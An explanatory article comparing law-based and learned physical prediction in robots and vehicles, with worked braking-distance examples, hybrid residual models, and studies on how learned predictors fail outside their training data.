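# Model-based and pattern-based physical prediction in AI systems, and how to check a prediction before acting on it

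## Two ways to predict what a physical system will do

Physical prediction means using present information about objects to work out what they will do next. A self-driving car, for example, must forecast whether the van ahead will clear the junction, and a robot arm must forecast whether a cup will slide or tip when the gripper pushes it. There are two basic ways to make such a forecast. One is to deduce it from a law of motion and some measured quantities. The other is to expect the new case to go the way similar past cases went. Many systems combine the two. The difference matters when deciding whether to rely on a forecast, because the two methods fail in different ways and allow different checks.

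### State, dynamics, rollout

Take a cup that someone has just pushed across a table towards the edge. The *state* of a physical system is the set of quantities that fix what it does next. For the cup these are its position, its speed and the friction between its base and the wood. The *dynamics* are the rule by which one state leads to the next. If the cup slides without tipping, and ordinary dry friction is all that slows it, the rule for a short time step Δt is

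$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + v_t\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{t+\Delta t} = v_t - \mu g\,\Delta t \quad (\text{until } v = 0)$$

where x is the distance covered, v the speed, μ the friction coefficient (a number for how strongly two surfaces grip) and g the acceleration due to gravity. One application of the rule gives a forecast a fraction of a second ahead. To get further, feed the result back in as the new start, and keep going until the cup stops or x passes the edge. That chain of steps is a *rollout*. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, keeps the word for imagined sequences and uses "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment. It is a useful habit, since a check in advance has only the rollout to work on.

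A camera supplies an *observation*, from which software has to infer the system's state. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the two equations control theory uses to keep these separate. The first, ẋ = f(x, u), describes how the state x changes under a control input u, and the second, y = g(x), describes what the sensors register. The cup's speed takes several frames to estimate, and no single picture shows the friction, so even a forecast from a perfect law is usually a probability. *When it all falls down*, a psychology paper, gives the example of a rolling pen that will most likely drop off the table but may stop just short.

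A *world model* is a learned system that predicts how a scene will change, often given the actions a robot intends. Researchers use the term loosely. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, also count hand-written equations as world models, while Oh notes that some authors now apply the term to internal representations with no standalone dynamics function. The rule or network that chooses the robot's actions is a separate component, called the *policy*.

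### Deduction and resemblance

*Model-based prediction* is a forecast derived from an explicit law and estimated quantities. For the cup, this means measuring its position and speed, estimating μ, and applying the sliding rule. If the law applies and the numbers are right, the prediction will be correct, even for a speed nobody has tried. The cup's mass does not appear in the rule, so the rule covers full and empty cups alike. The prediction can be wrong if the law omits a relevant factor, such as a wet ring under the cup, or if one of the numbers is wrong, but an engineer can check the assumptions one at a time.

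*Pattern-based prediction* is a forecast based on similarity to examples seen in training, with no stated law. A system might record a few thousand pushes, find the ones most like the present one, and predict that this cup will end up where those did. Psychologists call the simplest form of this induction an exemplar model. In *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, Smith, Hamrick and colleagues describe one for judging which of two colliding objects is heavier. It matched human performance with a weighted average of only 50 past experiences. They think the method fails for towers of blocks, because there are so many possible configurations and people still make predictions about towers unlike any they have seen.

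A neural network trained on video also bases its predictions on what followed similar scenes in its training data, although it doesn't store those scenes as a file of cases. Conditions within the range covered by the training data are *in-distribution*, and conditions outside it are *out-of-distribution*. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network has also learned something that works like the physical law outside that range.

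Predicting from similar past cases is sometimes more accurate than simulating the physics. *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone watching a baseball pitcher. A simulation based on the angle and speed the viewer can judge by eye, allowing for error in those estimates, would give the ball a rather low chance of ending up anywhere near the batter. Relying on the pitcher's known accuracy gives a much better prediction. The paper's other example is a cook scrambling eggs, who knows what heat does to an egg from having seen it happen, and hardly at all from physical chemistry.

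### Two confusions about the words

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act by trial and error, "model-based" has a much broader meaning. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, give the definition common in that field: a learned transition function T̂(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and action a, together with a learned predictor of reward. Dreamer, a series of agents that practise inside their own learned forecasts, is model-based in this sense. The same literature includes MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman play without access to the rules of its environments, by learning to predict only the quantities its planning needed. Neither contains a stated law of motion, so both are pattern-based by the definitions above. A reader who meets "model-based" in a robotics paper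 therefore has to find out whether somebody wrote the model down or trained it, because that determines what there is to check. Wang and colleagues compare the two traditions in a table. They describe the control-theory version, which uses physical variables and deterministic equations, as precise and interpretable but poorly scalable, and the learned version as efficient at planning but weakly interpretable.

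Neural networks can embody physical laws and symbolic models can work without any mechanics, so this distinction is also different from the one between symbols and neural networks, though people tend to equate them. *Physically Native World Models* (2026) proposes a learned model whose internal transitions respect geometry, energy and contact. It draws on Hamiltonian mechanics, which derives motion from a system's total energy. Zhang and colleagues describe symbolic world models whose state is a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the cup is on the table or the gripper is empty. A neural network reads these facts off the camera image, and each robot skill then switches facts on or off. Even a simulator built on Newtonian equations may get its friction values entirely from a fit against data.

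### What robots and vehicles run on

So it is better to think of the two methods as ends of a range. The physics engine is at the end based on physical laws. It is a program that takes the complete state at one moment, computes the complete state a small time step later, and repeats. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) notes that such simulators were traditionally the way to predict the effects of a robot's actions. It also notes that they simplify the physics to keep the computation feasible, which makes them less realistic, for example with objects that bend. Roboticists call the mismatch between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap.

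Fitting a simulator to recorded data is meant to narrow the gap between simulated and real motion. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe, engineers reconstruct the real scene in 3D, replay recorded interactions in the simulator, and adjust its parameters until the simulated motion matches the recorded motion. This fits the constants in the physical law to data without changing the law's form. Hybrid predictors use data for more than the constants, for example to learn a correction to the law's output.

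Latent world models predict without a stated physical law. An encoder compresses the camera image into a vector called the latent state, whose numbers have no assigned physical meaning. A second network learns how that vector changes from step to step given an action. Oh's generic version adds a memory of earlier frames and a decoder that can turn the vector back into an image. A rollout then needs only one real observation to start. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is similar. It predicts abstract representations of the future and never generates pixels.

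Action-conditioned video models are at the far end. They predict the coming frames themselves, given what the robot is about to do. Nvidia's Cosmos and DeepMind's Genie are the best-known families of video-generating world models. Many large video models have no separate state. Wang and colleagues observe that these models use the whole history of frames instead, which takes a lot of computation as the video gets longer. They also point out that if a prompt mentions a falling apple and the apple in the video falls, we can't tell whether the model used learned dynamics or followed the wording of the prompt.

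Learned models are attractive because they can cover more kinds of physical systems. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) points to deformable objects, fluids and granular material, which hand-designed engines model badly but a learned model can approximate directly from data. The two approaches are also converging in engineering practice. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers learned simulators and video world models in the same part as physics engines, and has another section on calibrating both simulators and world models with real data.

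A machine may use none of these methods, though. Vision-language-action models, a leading type of learned robot policy, mostly map camera images and an instruction straight to movements, so there is no forecast to examine. Newer *world action models* couple the choice of action to a prediction of what the scene will look like. The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports on a survey, from Fudan University and two other institutions, that sorts about a hundred papers on these models into two designs. In a cascaded design, a world model generates the future scene and a second module extracts the motor commands from it. A joint design produces both in one model. Speed is still a problem. DreamZero, a joint model, makes about seven predictions a second, while traditional robot controllers run at around fifty. Classical methods also remain an option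 at the lowest level of control. Zhang and colleagues mention model-predictive control, which repeatedly runs a model forward over candidate actions and executes the best one.

Driving systems show the same range, from modular pipelines of decision, planning and control to single end-to-end networks. Zidan and colleagues describe two research systems that use latent world models. LCDrive alternates between proposing actions and using its model to predict their results, while FutureX turns its model on only when the scene is complex enough to warrant it.

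These designs differ greatly in how easy their forecasts are to check. A cascaded model that generates full frames lets a person or a program inspect them before the arm moves. Some designs save computation by skipping the frames and passing the video model's internal features to the action module, but Zhang and colleagues concede that these features are harder to inspect.

### Do people run a physics engine?

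Psychologists have argued over which of these two methods people use. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", which runs a rough 3D model of the scene forward in time several times, with some noise in each run. In their first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 randomly stacked towers of ten blocks and rated on a seven-point scale whether each would fall. The researchers ran an ordinary rigid-body simulator on the same towers, shifting the blocks slightly at random (the standard deviation was a fifth of a block's shorter side) and adding forces about as strong as a light tap. The simulator's averaged results correlated with people's average judgments at 0.92. The correlation was only 0.64 for an exact simulation without noise, which gives the correct outcome for each tower.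 One tower was balanced finely enough to stand, but the noisy simulation predicted that it would almost certainly fall, and people rated it among the least stable.

Battaglia and colleagues also tested whether people rely on learned combinations of geometric features, such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. These features predicted people's judgments less well than the noisy simulation did in every experiment. In the hardest experiment, people judged whether mostly red or mostly yellow blocks would fall off a table when something bumped it. The shapes varied and there were obstacles along the edges, but the simulation's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.86 to 0.89.

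Davis and colleagues reply that the theory is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because people draw many physical conclusions that simulation cannot reach, or can reach only with an absurd amount of computation. If an airline loses a locked suitcase with a shirt in it, and the case turns up three days later in the wrong city, battered but still locked, anyone can say that the shirt is inside. No one could simulate those three days, because no one knows what happened in them, but people need only the rule that an object in a closed container stays there. The theory is too strong because people make large mistakes that a noisy but correct physics would not produce. They misjudge balance beams, which obey the same mechanics as block towers. They also sometimes rate two events together as likelier than one of them alone, which no set of simulation runs could yield, however noisy. On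 this view, the experiments favour the theory by their choice of material, as when the 2013 paper opens with a stack of dishes and then tests towers of rectangular blocks.

Smith and colleagues, who defend the simulation theory, attribute many of the errors to a separate system for abstract reasoning, which diagrams and requests for explanation engage. When a pendulum's string is cut, people place a bucket quite accurately to catch the bob but do very badly when asked to draw its path, which fits this account well. Davis and colleagues see the same result as a problem for the theory. They argue that it makes no general, testable predictions until someone can say beforehand which problems people will solve with accurate simulation.

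Later evidence suggests that people use both methods. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) had people predict the angle at which marbles would pour out of a container. Simulation matched their judgments in the simpler cases, but a linear rule of thumb matched better when simulation would have taken too long. Battaglia and colleagues had suspected such a fallback in 2013. But Pramod and Kanwisher (2026), introducing the symposium *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines*, still list pattern recognition and approximate simulation as competing accounts.

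Davis and colleagues are no less critical of learned predictors. They wrote in 2021 that, before such a system is in use, there is no way to predict whether it will arrive at the right generalisations or what anomalies it will show. The methods for checking a forecast in advance are attempts to overcome this limitation.

### What "verified in advance" can mean

People use "advance verification" to mean four different things. All of them are weaker than comparing a forecast with the outcome, which nobody can do until the outcome exists.

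1. A proof under assumptions. Someone shows mathematically that for every starting speed and every friction value within stated ranges, the cup stops short of the edge. The locked suitcase is a homely relative of this, since the container rule covers every way the shirt might have been thrown about without tracing any of them. It leaves unproved that the real cup and table satisfy the assumptions.
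2. A statistical guarantee. Past forecast errors yield a band around the new forecast, with a stated chance, say 95%, that the outcome will fall inside. It leaves unproved that the new push is of the same sort as the pushes that set the band.
3. Agreement with earlier recorded outcomes. The predictor gets the starting conditions of old pushes, and someone compares its answers with where those cups ended up. It leaves unproved everything about conditions that the recordings lack.
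4. A consistency check on one forecast. Does the predicted cup sink into the table, or speed up with nothing pushing it? The survey that The Decoder reports on raises the possibility of testing planned movements against physical rules in this way before a robot carries them out. It leaves unproved that the forecast is true, because a cup that stops in time and a cup that falls can both obey every rule on the list.

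The kind of predictor limits which checks an engineer can use. A proof requires an explicit description of the dynamics, which is easy to get from a formula but hard to extract from a video model. Error bands and replays of old runs require only forecasts and records of what happened, so an engineer can use them with either kind of predictor.

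## Working one forecast both ways, and combining the two

The rule for the sliding cup also gives the stopping distance of a car. On a level road, braking takes μg off the speed every second, so a car travelling at speed v stops after v/(μg) seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, and multiplying the two gives

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

With μ = 0.7, a plausible value for dry asphalt, and g = 9.81 m/s², the car needs 7.3 m to stop from 10 m/s, 29.1 m from 20 m/s and 65.5 m from 30 m/s, which is motorway speed.

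A predictor with no formula, only records of stops from 10 and 20 m/s, can also be asked for the stopping distance from 30 m/s. If it copies the nearest case, it predicts 29.1 m. If it draws a straight line through the two records, it predicts 51.0 m. Even the better prediction is dangerous, because after 51.0 m the real car is still moving at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. The same line does well between the records. For 15 m/s it predicts 18.2 m and the true distance is 16.4 m, so the error is under 2 m and on the safe side. Two records alone cannot show that the true curve bends upwards. Because of this bend, a line through two points on the curve runs slightly above it between them and further and further below it beyond them.

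The formula does work at 30 m/s, but it needs a value for μ. If the road is wet and μ is really 0.35, the car needs 58.2 m to stop from 20 m/s, but the formula with the dry value gives 29.1 m. The car would still be moving at 14 m/s at that point, coincidentally the same speed as in the other failure. A predictor with records from that wet road would have given 58.2 m without anyone measuring friction.

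### How each kind goes wrong

The wet-road forecast is wrong because one parameter is wrong. Distance is proportional to 1/μ, so using twice the true friction value halves the predicted distance, and nothing in the forecast reveals the mistake. Soft objects are even harder to predict. In *Learning Physics-Guided Residual Dynamics for Deformable Object Simulation*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled objects such as ropes, flags and soft toys as point masses joined by springs. Such a simulator needs values for stiffness, damping, ground friction and other parameters, which are difficult to obtain in practice.

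A law can also leave something out. The braking formula assumes that the brakes work immediately. If they take half a second, a car at 30 m/s travels another 15 m before it starts to slow. *TossingBot* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples from throwing, where the textbook formula treats the object as a point moving under gravity alone. Air resistance slows a ping-pong ball considerably after release, and a screwdriver held by its shaft swings forward and leaves the gripper faster than the gripper is moving.

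Even a careful simulator has trouble with contact and friction, because forces jump when two things touch and a surface can switch abruptly from gripping to sliding. In the spring-mass simulation of Patel and colleagues, a teddy bear slipped away from the gripper that was poking it. Contact also makes the forecast sensitive to the starting state. For a car on an open road, a speedometer that reads 29 m/s when the true speed is 30 m/s shortens the forecast by 4.3 m, which is a bad error but proportionate to the misreading. But a rope that starts a few millimetres from its assumed position may catch on the edge of a slot and never go through. Small errors can also grow over the many steps of a rollout.

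Pattern-based forecasts can fail when the data have gaps, as with the stop from 30 m/s. They can also fail when a new case resembles past ones but differs in a way that matters, which is harder to notice. If the records contain only speeds and distances, a stop from 20 m/s on a wet road looks identical to one on a dry road, so the predictor finds an exact match and returns 29.1 m. Camera images help only if they show the difference and the training data include both kinds of road.

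A forecast made without a physical law can also be physically absurd. Patel and colleagues tested two purely learned simulators. In one, the gripper's fingers sank into the teddy bear, and in the other, all the feathers of a duster moved upwards. The spring-mass simulator also got the duster wrong, but the reason is easier to find. It used a single stiffness for the whole object, so the rigid stem bent.

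### Adding a correction, or refitting the law

An engineer with a formula and some records can use both. Suppose her braking formula assumes μ = 0.7, and her two recorded stops, from 10 and 20 m/s, were both longer than it predicts. The road may have only half the grip she assumed, or the grip may be as assumed and the brakes may engage half a second late. She could keep μ = 0.7 and add a correction to the formula, here a straight line through the two errors, or she could refit μ to the two records by least squares. The table gives the resulting forecasts for 30 m/s.

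| Forecast for 30 m/s | If μ is really 0.35 | If the brakes are half a second late |
|---|---|---|
| True stopping distance | 131.1 m | 80.5 m |
| Formula with μ = 0.7 | 65.5 m | 65.5 m |
| Straight line through the two records | 101.9 m | 66.0 m |
| Formula plus straight-line correction | 116.5 m | 80.5 m |
| Formula with refitted μ | 131.1 m | 89.4 m |

Refitting is exactly right when the law has the right shape and only a number is off. The correction is exactly right when it can match the shape of the missing effect, as it can for the half-second delay, which adds a distance proportional to speed. A correction with the wrong shape still extrapolates badly, though its error on the wet road is half that of the straight line used without a formula. If the engineer refits a law that lacks something, the number she gets has no physical meaning. In the right-hand column, the best fit is μ =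 0.51, which is not the road's actual friction. The problem is visible in the records, where the slow stop implies 0.42 and the fast one 0.52, although one road should give the same value for both.

Roboticists call the learned correction a residual. The physical model computes its prediction, then a neural network takes the current state, often along with that prediction, and outputs an amount to add. Training adjusts the network until the sums match the records. The choice of which quantity to correct can matter a lot. Patel and colleagues first corrected the positions of their simulated points, and the simulation occasionally became unstable, probably because positions and velocities no longer agreed. Correcting the velocities and computing the positions from them fixed the problem.

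A residual guarantees very little, because nothing in the basic design keeps it small or sensible at 30 m/s if training stopped at 20. In *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026) survey more than 200 works that build physical knowledge into robot learning, and they warn that a hybrid's guarantees may cover only the analytical part. Some designs offer stronger guarantees. For example, the survey describes how Donati and colleagues (2025) restrict the correction for a vehicle model to a short weighted sum of candidate formulas, which lets them derive bounds on the error of the fitted parameters.

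### Networks built to conserve energy

Another approach puts the physics inside the network. In a Hamiltonian neural network, which Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2019, the network outputs one number, the energy H, for any positions q and momenta p (in simple cases, mass times velocity). Hamilton's equations then turn H into motion:

$$\dot q = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

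The dots mean rates of change. By the chain rule, the rate of change of H along this motion is

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\,\dot q + \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\,\dot p = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0$$

So whatever function the network has learned, the motion conserves it.

That guarantee applies to the learned H, which may differ from the true energy, and it holds for continuous time. A computer moves in finite steps, and Piccinini and colleagues note that long rollouts stay consistent only if the stepping routine preserves the same structure. Another problem is that robots rarely measure momentum directly. The plain design is wrong for the braking car because brakes turn motion into heat, and a car that conserved its energy on a level road would never stop. Port-Hamiltonian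 networks account for this with explicit terms for energy that leaves the system and for outside forces.

Deep Lagrangian Networks, which Lutter and colleagues proposed in the same year, start from the difference between kinetic and potential energy. One network learns the inertia matrix M(q), which describes how strongly a robot in a given pose resists acceleration at each joint, and another learns the potential energy. The equations of mechanics then give

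$$M(q)\,\ddot q + c(q,\dot q) + g(q) = \tau$$

where c collects the forces that arise from the motion itself, g(q) is gravity's pull on the joints, and τ stands for the motor torques and any other outside forces. The design builds M as a triangular matrix times its own transpose, with a positive diagonal, so the kinetic energy of a moving arm can never come out as zero or negative.

Both networks receive only positions, so the equation, not the data, determines how inertial forces depend on speed. The straight-line braking predictor lacked such an equation. Even if an arm has moved only slowly in training, the forecast of its inertial forces still has the right form for fast movements. The original design includes no structure for friction and assumes that τ is either fully measured or consists of the control inputs alone, so later versions add friction models. Contact also needs a separate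 model.

### Penalties and gradients

Physics can also enter through training alone. The usual training score measures how far the network's output is from the records. The engineer adds a second term that grows when the output breaks an equation. If the network outputs a predicted speed v̂(t) for a braking car, the score could be the average of

$$(\hat v - v_{\text{measured}})^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{d\hat v}{dt} + \mu g\right)^2$$

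where λ sets how much the law counts against the data. The second term needs no measured outcome, so the engineer can apply it to stops from 30 m/s that nobody has recorded. This is attractive, but Piccinini and colleagues point out that such terms act only during training and influence later forecasts only through the parameters they leave behind. Once training is over, no part of the network enforces the equation. A low average penalty is also compatible with a large violation at some speed that the engineer did not sample. And the penalty has a μ in it, so on a wet road a dry value pulls the network towards the wrong answer.

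Engineers can also use gradients to fit a simulator to recorded motion. Calculus shows how the gap between forecast and record would change with each parameter. For the stop from 20 m/s,

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{v^2}{2\mu^2 g} \approx -41.6 \text{ m} \quad \text{at } \mu = 0.7$$

so lowering μ by 0.01 lengthens the predicted stop by about 0.4 m. The wet-road record is 29 m longer than the forecast, so μ has to come down, and repeated small steps bring it to 0.35. One stop hardly needs this machinery. But the same calculation gives a direction for a great many parameters at once, whereas search methods without gradients, according to Patel and colleagues, can tune only a handful before they become impractical.

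The fitted simulator follows its own law at every speed. If the search has found the best values, the simulator matches the records as well as the form of that law allows, but the values may still be fictitious, like the 0.51 above. Contact is again the weak point, because collisions and switches between sticking and sliding can make the gradient explode or vanish. Patel and colleagues therefore fitted their main simulator with an evolutionary search that needs no gradients.

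### TossingBot: a throw in three versions

In 2019, Zeng and colleagues directly compared a formula, a learned model and a combination of the two. A robot arm had to pick objects out of a cluttered bin and throw them into 12 boxes beyond its reach. The researchers fixed the release point and the upward angle of 45°, so the release speed was the only unknown. All three versions learned how to grasp, but they set the speed differently. The formula-only version calculated it from the ballistic equation. The learned-only version predicted it from a camera image and the distance to the box. The combined version, which they call residual physics, added a learned correction to the formula's speed.

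Misses were as useful as hits for training. An overhead camera recorded which box the object landed in, and the program calculated the speed the formula would have prescribed for that box. Subtracting this speed from the speed actually used gave the right correction for that throw. Each version trained for 15,000 attempts and then made 1,000 test attempts. The table shows the percentage of throws that landed in the intended box.

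| Version | Simulated hammers | Simulated new objects | Real familiar objects | Real new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only | 32.8 | 28.4 | not reported | not reported |
| Learned, after pretraining on the formula's answers | 47.8 | 35.0 | 54.2 | 52.0 |
| Formula only | 70.4 | 50.0 | 61.3 | 58.5 |
| Formula plus correction | 81.2 | 66.5 | 84.7 | 82.3 |

The formula alone did better than learning alone in every test, even after 15,000 attempts, and combining them did better than either. For balls in simulation, the formula alone already scored 98.6%, and the learned correction barely improved on that. The correction helped most where the formula was most wrong, which was with objects whose flight depends on where the gripper holds them and in the real world, where air affects the flight. Fifteen untrained people, throwing the same new objects from the robot's position, averaged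 80.1%.

Some of the improvement may not come from better prediction. The robot learned which grasps to use from whether its throws succeeded, and Zeng and colleagues say that it could improve either by learning good corrections or by avoiding grasps that make the flight hard to predict. Both are equally useful in a working robot, but if it avoids some grasps, the success rate only measures throws it has chosen. One could not count on 80% if the robot had to throw a hammer from a bad grip. The system also never outputs a predicted landing point, so there is no explicit forecast to check before the throw.

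### Judging at a glance against simulating

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*, asked whether a machine needs to simulate at all. They used PHYRE-B, a set of 2D puzzles in which the player places one red ball before anything moves. The player solves the puzzle if the resulting motion achieves a goal, such as making a green object touch a blue one. PHYRE-B has 25 puzzle templates with 100 variants each. Programs are tested on either new variants of familiar templates or five templates they have never seen. Scores go up to 100 and are higher when programs solve puzzles in fewer attempts.

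First they compared two methods. A plain image classifier looked at the opening scene and judged whether the ball would solve the task. RPIN, the leading method at the time, forecast the objects' movements for ten steps and judged from that forecast. On familiar templates, the classifier scored 84.2 and RPIN 85.5. On unseen templates, the classifier scored 56.3 and RPIN 50.9, although the classifier had received no information about how objects move.

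The two programs differed in many ways, so this comparison can't settle much by itself. The next experiments kept the judging network the same and changed only its input. With the opening frame alone, it scored 73.5 on familiar templates and 46.0 on unseen ones. With four frames from the true simulator, spaced a second apart, it scored 86.8 and 73.8. With eight simulator frames, it scored about 95 on both. But when a learned video predictor supplied the three later frames, the benefit disappeared. The scores were 75.2 and 46.4 when the predictor and judge trained together, and 64.9 and 44.3 when the predictor trained first and the judge then trained on its output.

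So rollouts helped a great deal when they were accurate, and otherwise made no difference or did harm. The separately trained predictor generated much better frames than the jointly trained one, with about a thirteenth of the error on familiar templates, but still led to worse decisions. Li and colleagues think the jointly trained system compensated by relying less on the predicted future and more on the opening scene. This is a concern for checking a robot by looking at its predicted video, because a system like this can display a forecast that hardly affects its decision.

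Li and colleagues tested on a single benchmark and report finding no measure of how accurate a forecast has to be before it helps. The video predictor predates current world models. Their result is best read as a reason to ask whether any newer system makes better decisions with its forecasts than with only the opening scene.

### Hybrids for robots since 2025

Patel and colleagues repeated the three-way comparison in 2026 with six objects that bend: a rope, a sheet of paper, a flag, a floppy toy sloth, a duster and the teddy bear. The training data were 100 overlapping four-second episodes, cut from about three and a half minutes of recording. The hybrid had the lowest average position error on all six objects. For the rope, its error was 2.6 cm, against 4.4 cm for the spring-mass simulator and 3.3 cm for the better of the learned simulators. For the teddy bear, the errors were 1.3, 5.8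 and 1.5 cm, in the same order. Neither pure method was better overall. Both learned simulators were far more accurate than the spring-mass simulator on the teddy bear, but it was more accurate on the sloth (3.2 cm against 4.0 cm for the better learned one).

A spring-mass simulator fitted by gradient, whose stiffness could vary across the object, did better than the simpler one on every object but still worse than the hybrid. This agrees with the braking table: better values cannot add an effect that the law leaves out. But many of the hybrid's leads are smaller than the variation between episodes, and the 20 test episodes come from only 42 seconds of recording of the same objects. Although the ranking is consistent, the margins could easily change with more data.

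The difference was larger when a robot acted on the forecasts. The robot had to thread a rope through a narrow slot, and it chose each movement by predicting the outcomes of many candidates, re-planning after every step. It succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with the hybrid and in 2 of 10 with the tuned spring-mass simulator, whose small errors kept making the rope hit the edges of the slot. The correction's training data included no rope touching a slot, so the correction was useful somewhat outside the range of that data. The test did not include a learned-only version, and ten trials per method is a small sample.

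*EMPIRIC* (2026) applies the idea to mechanisms that a simulator lacks altogether. A robot starts with an ordinary physics engine, experiments on its surroundings, and learns what to add. In a simulated task with a fan, it added a directional force and left gravity, contact and the robot's own skills to the engine. The resulting model also worked for new arrangements of the objects. The paper reports 25 successes in 25 attempts in one comparison, matching a planner that had the true dynamics. It compares *EMPIRIC* with rival methods only in simulation, not on the real robot. It also notes that a learned model can be useful without being accurate. This helps with planning, but it makes a record of completed tasks weak evidence that any particular forecast is correct.

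According to the survey by Piccinini and colleagues, researchers still test the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian designs mostly on simple systems such as pendulums and carts, and tests on four-legged and humanoid robots are only beginning to appear. Different ways of adding physics could work together, but few studies compare them systematically. The survey also cites Rosenfelder and colleagues (2025), who found that purely data-driven models of a certain type did not recover the basic constraint on a two-wheeled robot, that its wheels roll without slipping, until the designers built it in.

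Video world models have also begun to use physics, and wrong parameters can cause errors there too. Mao and colleagues (2025) rebuild a generated scene in a physics simulator and use a vision-language model to estimate the masses and friction values from images. Piccinini and colleagues observe that the physical consistency of such systems depends on the quality of the outside models and their estimates. If the image doesn't show that the road is wet, a correct law will still give a stopping distance 29 m too short.

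## Testing a predictor on conditions left out of its training

An engineer whose braking records end at 20 m/s cannot use them to check a prediction for 30 m/s, but she can test how her predictor behaves beyond its training data. She trains it only on stops from speeds up to 15 m/s, then compares its predictions for the faster stops with the recorded results. The general procedure has four steps.

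1. List the physical quantities that vary in the task. For braking these include speed, friction, load and slope.
2. Choose which values to withhold. These can be ranges, such as all speeds above 15 m/s, or combinations, such as high speed on a wet road when training includes each of them separately.
3. Train on everything else.
4. Measure the error on new cases inside the training range and on the withheld cases, and compare the two.

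The usual test of a learned predictor skips the second step. The tester shuffles the records, trains the predictor on most of them and tests it on the rest. Suppose the engineer has records of eleven stops on dry asphalt, one at each whole-number speed from 10 to 20 m/s, and her predictor draws a straight line through the two records nearest in speed. If she sets aside the stop from 15 m/s, the predicted stopping distance is off by 7 cm. The error stays below 15 cm whichever stop she sets aside, so this predictor looks about as good as the correct formula, but at 30 m/s its prediction is 8 m too short.

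More data of the same kind makes the shuffled test even more misleading. With records spaced 0.5 m/s apart, the typical error in that test falls from 7 cm to 2 cm, but the forecast for 30 m/s is still 7.6 m short. A random split draws test cases from the same range as the training cases, so it measures *interpolation* (prediction between known cases) but not *extrapolation* (prediction beyond them).

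Combinations of conditions need their own test, because a predictor can fail on a combination even when each condition in it appeared in the training data. Suppose the engineer trains a predictor on stops from 10 and 20 m/s on a dry road (7.3 and 29.1 m) and one from 10 m/s on a wet road (14.6 m). If the predictor learns that a wet road adds 7.3 m, it will forecast 36.4 m for a stop from 20 m/s in the wet. The true distance is 58.2 m, because stopping distance is inversely proportional to friction, and the wet road doubles it at both speeds.

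### Moving balls on a blank background

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to video generators in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They used a 2D simulator to make videos of three situations: one ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding without loss of energy, and one ball falling along a parabola. The training videos covered radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4, in the simulator's units. The withheld videos had radii outside the training range, speeds outside it (below 0.8 or from 4.5 to 6), or both. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to show the speed, and generated the remaining 29 of 32 frames.

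The researchers then measured the balls' speeds in the generated videos and compared them with the simulator's. This method gives an error of 0.010 even for a ground-truth video, because reading positions off pixels is imprecise, so no model could be expected to do better. For constant-speed motion, a model with 310 million parameters and 3 million training videos had an error of 0.012 inside the training range. Its error outside that range was 0.427, about 36 times as large.

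Using larger models and more training videos reduced the in-range error but did not consistently reduce the out-of-range error. With the smallest model (22.5 million parameters) and 30,000 videos, the in-range error was 0.022. The mid-sized model's out-of-range error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A 456-million-parameter model did no better. In the collision task, supplying the initial state as numbers did not help, and adding a description in words made the out-of-range errors clearly worse. The network that compresses the videos could encode and decode a true video with almost no added error, so it was not the cause.

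### Gaps and edges

A test condition can be outside the training data because it falls in a gap between trained values or beyond their range. Kang and colleagues trained models on videos of slow balls (1.0 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4.0), with nothing in between. When the opening frames showed a ball moving at a medium speed, the generated ball tended to slow down or speed up towards one of the two training ranges. With a narrower gap, the model got most of the missing speeds right. It also improved when the researchers included some medium speeds in the training set while keeping the total number of videos the same.

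For collisions, two initial speeds vary, so each training case is a point on a plane. The researchers left square holes in the region that training covered. The *convex hull* of the training points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. Errors in holes inside the hull were about as small as in training, but errors outside the hull were large.

A forecast can fail when the new case lies inside the hull of the training cases. In the first experiment, a medium speed lay inside the hull of slow and fast ones, but the forecast failed when the gap between them was wide. When many quantities vary, most of the hull also contains no training cases. A better test of whether a forecast is safe to use is how close the nearest training cases are and whether they surround the new one.

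### What the forecast falls back on

Kang and colleagues also examined how the models' predictions went wrong. They trained one model only on fast balls moving from left to right (speeds 2.5 to 4.0) and tested it on slow ones. The generated balls moved in the right direction but too fast. They then trained a second model on the same videos plus their mirror images, so that half the balls moved from right to left. This model sometimes generated a slow ball that started moving right, as in the opening frames, and then suddenly reversed.

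No version of the law of inertia produces that reversal. According to the paper, the model imitates the closest training example, which was sometimes a mirrored video. That can't be quite right if "closest" refers to velocity, because a ball moving right at 1.0 is nearer to 2.5 than to −2.5. The videos must be similar in some other respect, perhaps in their pixels.

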